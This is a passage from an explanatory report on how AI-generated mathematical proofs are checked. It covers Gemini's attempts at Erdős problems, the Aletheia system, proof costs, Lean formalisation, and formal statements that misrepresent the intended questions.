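A model can also write its proof in ordinary language, which avoids the work of formalising it, but then someone has to read the proof. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. A model screened the solutions, and experts then reviewed those that passed.

| Stage | Number |
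|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the model's screening | 212 |
| Solutions that experts could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |
| Of these, already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Of these, apparently new | 5 |

Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 were wrong, although the screening model had passed them all. Another 50 were valid answers to a misreading of the problem. The experts graded about 15 solutions for every one that answered the intended question, and 40 for every apparently new one. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard.

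Published counts of the new solutions differ. The later paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) counts four, and rates the novelty of three as negligible and the other as minor. It excludes another problem whose solution was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

The same paper describes the system, Aletheia. One part writes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a preset limit. Aletheia can also give up, which saves the experts' time. It returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and 96% of these were right. On a set of PhD-level exercises it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of those answers were right. On the Erdős problems, only 31.5% of the graded solutions were even technically correct. The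 formula for the precision ceiling predicts a drop in accuracy like this, because right answers are much rarer among attempts at open problems. The experiments used different versions of the model, though, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Proofs in ordinary language can be cheap to generate. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems with short known solutions, compared systems on ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that makes heavier use of the same model, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra solutions cost over $900 each. Neither figure includes the cost of having thirty experts meet for two days to grade the proofs.

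### Does the formal statement match the question?

Lean checks the proof, so an expert doesn't have to read it, but someone still has the much smaller task of reading the theorem statement and its definitions. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal translation can compile, and even have a valid proof, yet change the meaning of the original question.

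A small ambiguity in a formal statement can lead an agent to prove something other than what was intended. Two of the Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of the numbers up to $N$ that belong to the set as $N$ grows. That share may never settle on one value, so mathematicians distinguish a lower density from an upper one. The formal statements assumed that it did settle, and the agent found proofs for that reading. After people amended the statements, the agent solved the new versions too.

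If a formal statement misrepresents the original question, every candidate proof is checked against the wrong statement, so neither more samples nor more checks will reveal the error. Wrong statements may also be easier to prove than faithful ones, in which case an automated search would favour them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements are too easy, and a system proves half of these but only 2% of the faithful ones. It would produce about 30 proofs, and 10 of them would answer the wrong question.

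Some safeguards take little computation. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, and required the agent to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence before attempting the conjecture. They then reviewed the results by hand and kept 44 proofs.

For larger claims, review of the formal statements can lag behind the proofs. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow with an added force. Lean had accepted the proof of about 230,000 lines, but critics questioned whether its formal statement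 matched the informal one.

### The work of formalising

If a formal proof in Lean uses a theorem that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain, it has to derive the theorem rather than cite it from the literature. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, its written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that the library lacked. Liu gives a larger example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, which consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

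Formal benchmarks can therefore understate mathematical ability, since a model may find a correct argument but the budget may run out before it can formalise it. Part of the $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős pays for this formalisation. The cost also varies by field. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where the library is mature and problems often break down into manageable parts.

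### Questions without an exact checker

Solutions to some problems can be checked with little computation and without a formal proof because they are concrete objects, such as graphs or polynomials, that a program can test directly. Most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement. Writing a reliable test can also be difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in July 2026, two problems were dropped from an earlier Epoch AI benchmark of open problems because their checkers would have missed too many correct solutions.

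Outside mathematics and software, answers often can't be checked exactly. No program can prove that an essay is persuasive, and a medical diagnosis has no formal statement. Even in software, code can pass every test and still not do what the user wanted. In these cases the system has to use the imperfect verifiers described in earlier sections.

Better verifiers for ordinary language could narrow the difference. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another checks whether each is real. It found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. It also found an error in a number theory paper after three other systems had found none in twelve rounds of review. Still, a proof may contain errors even when a verifier like this finds none.
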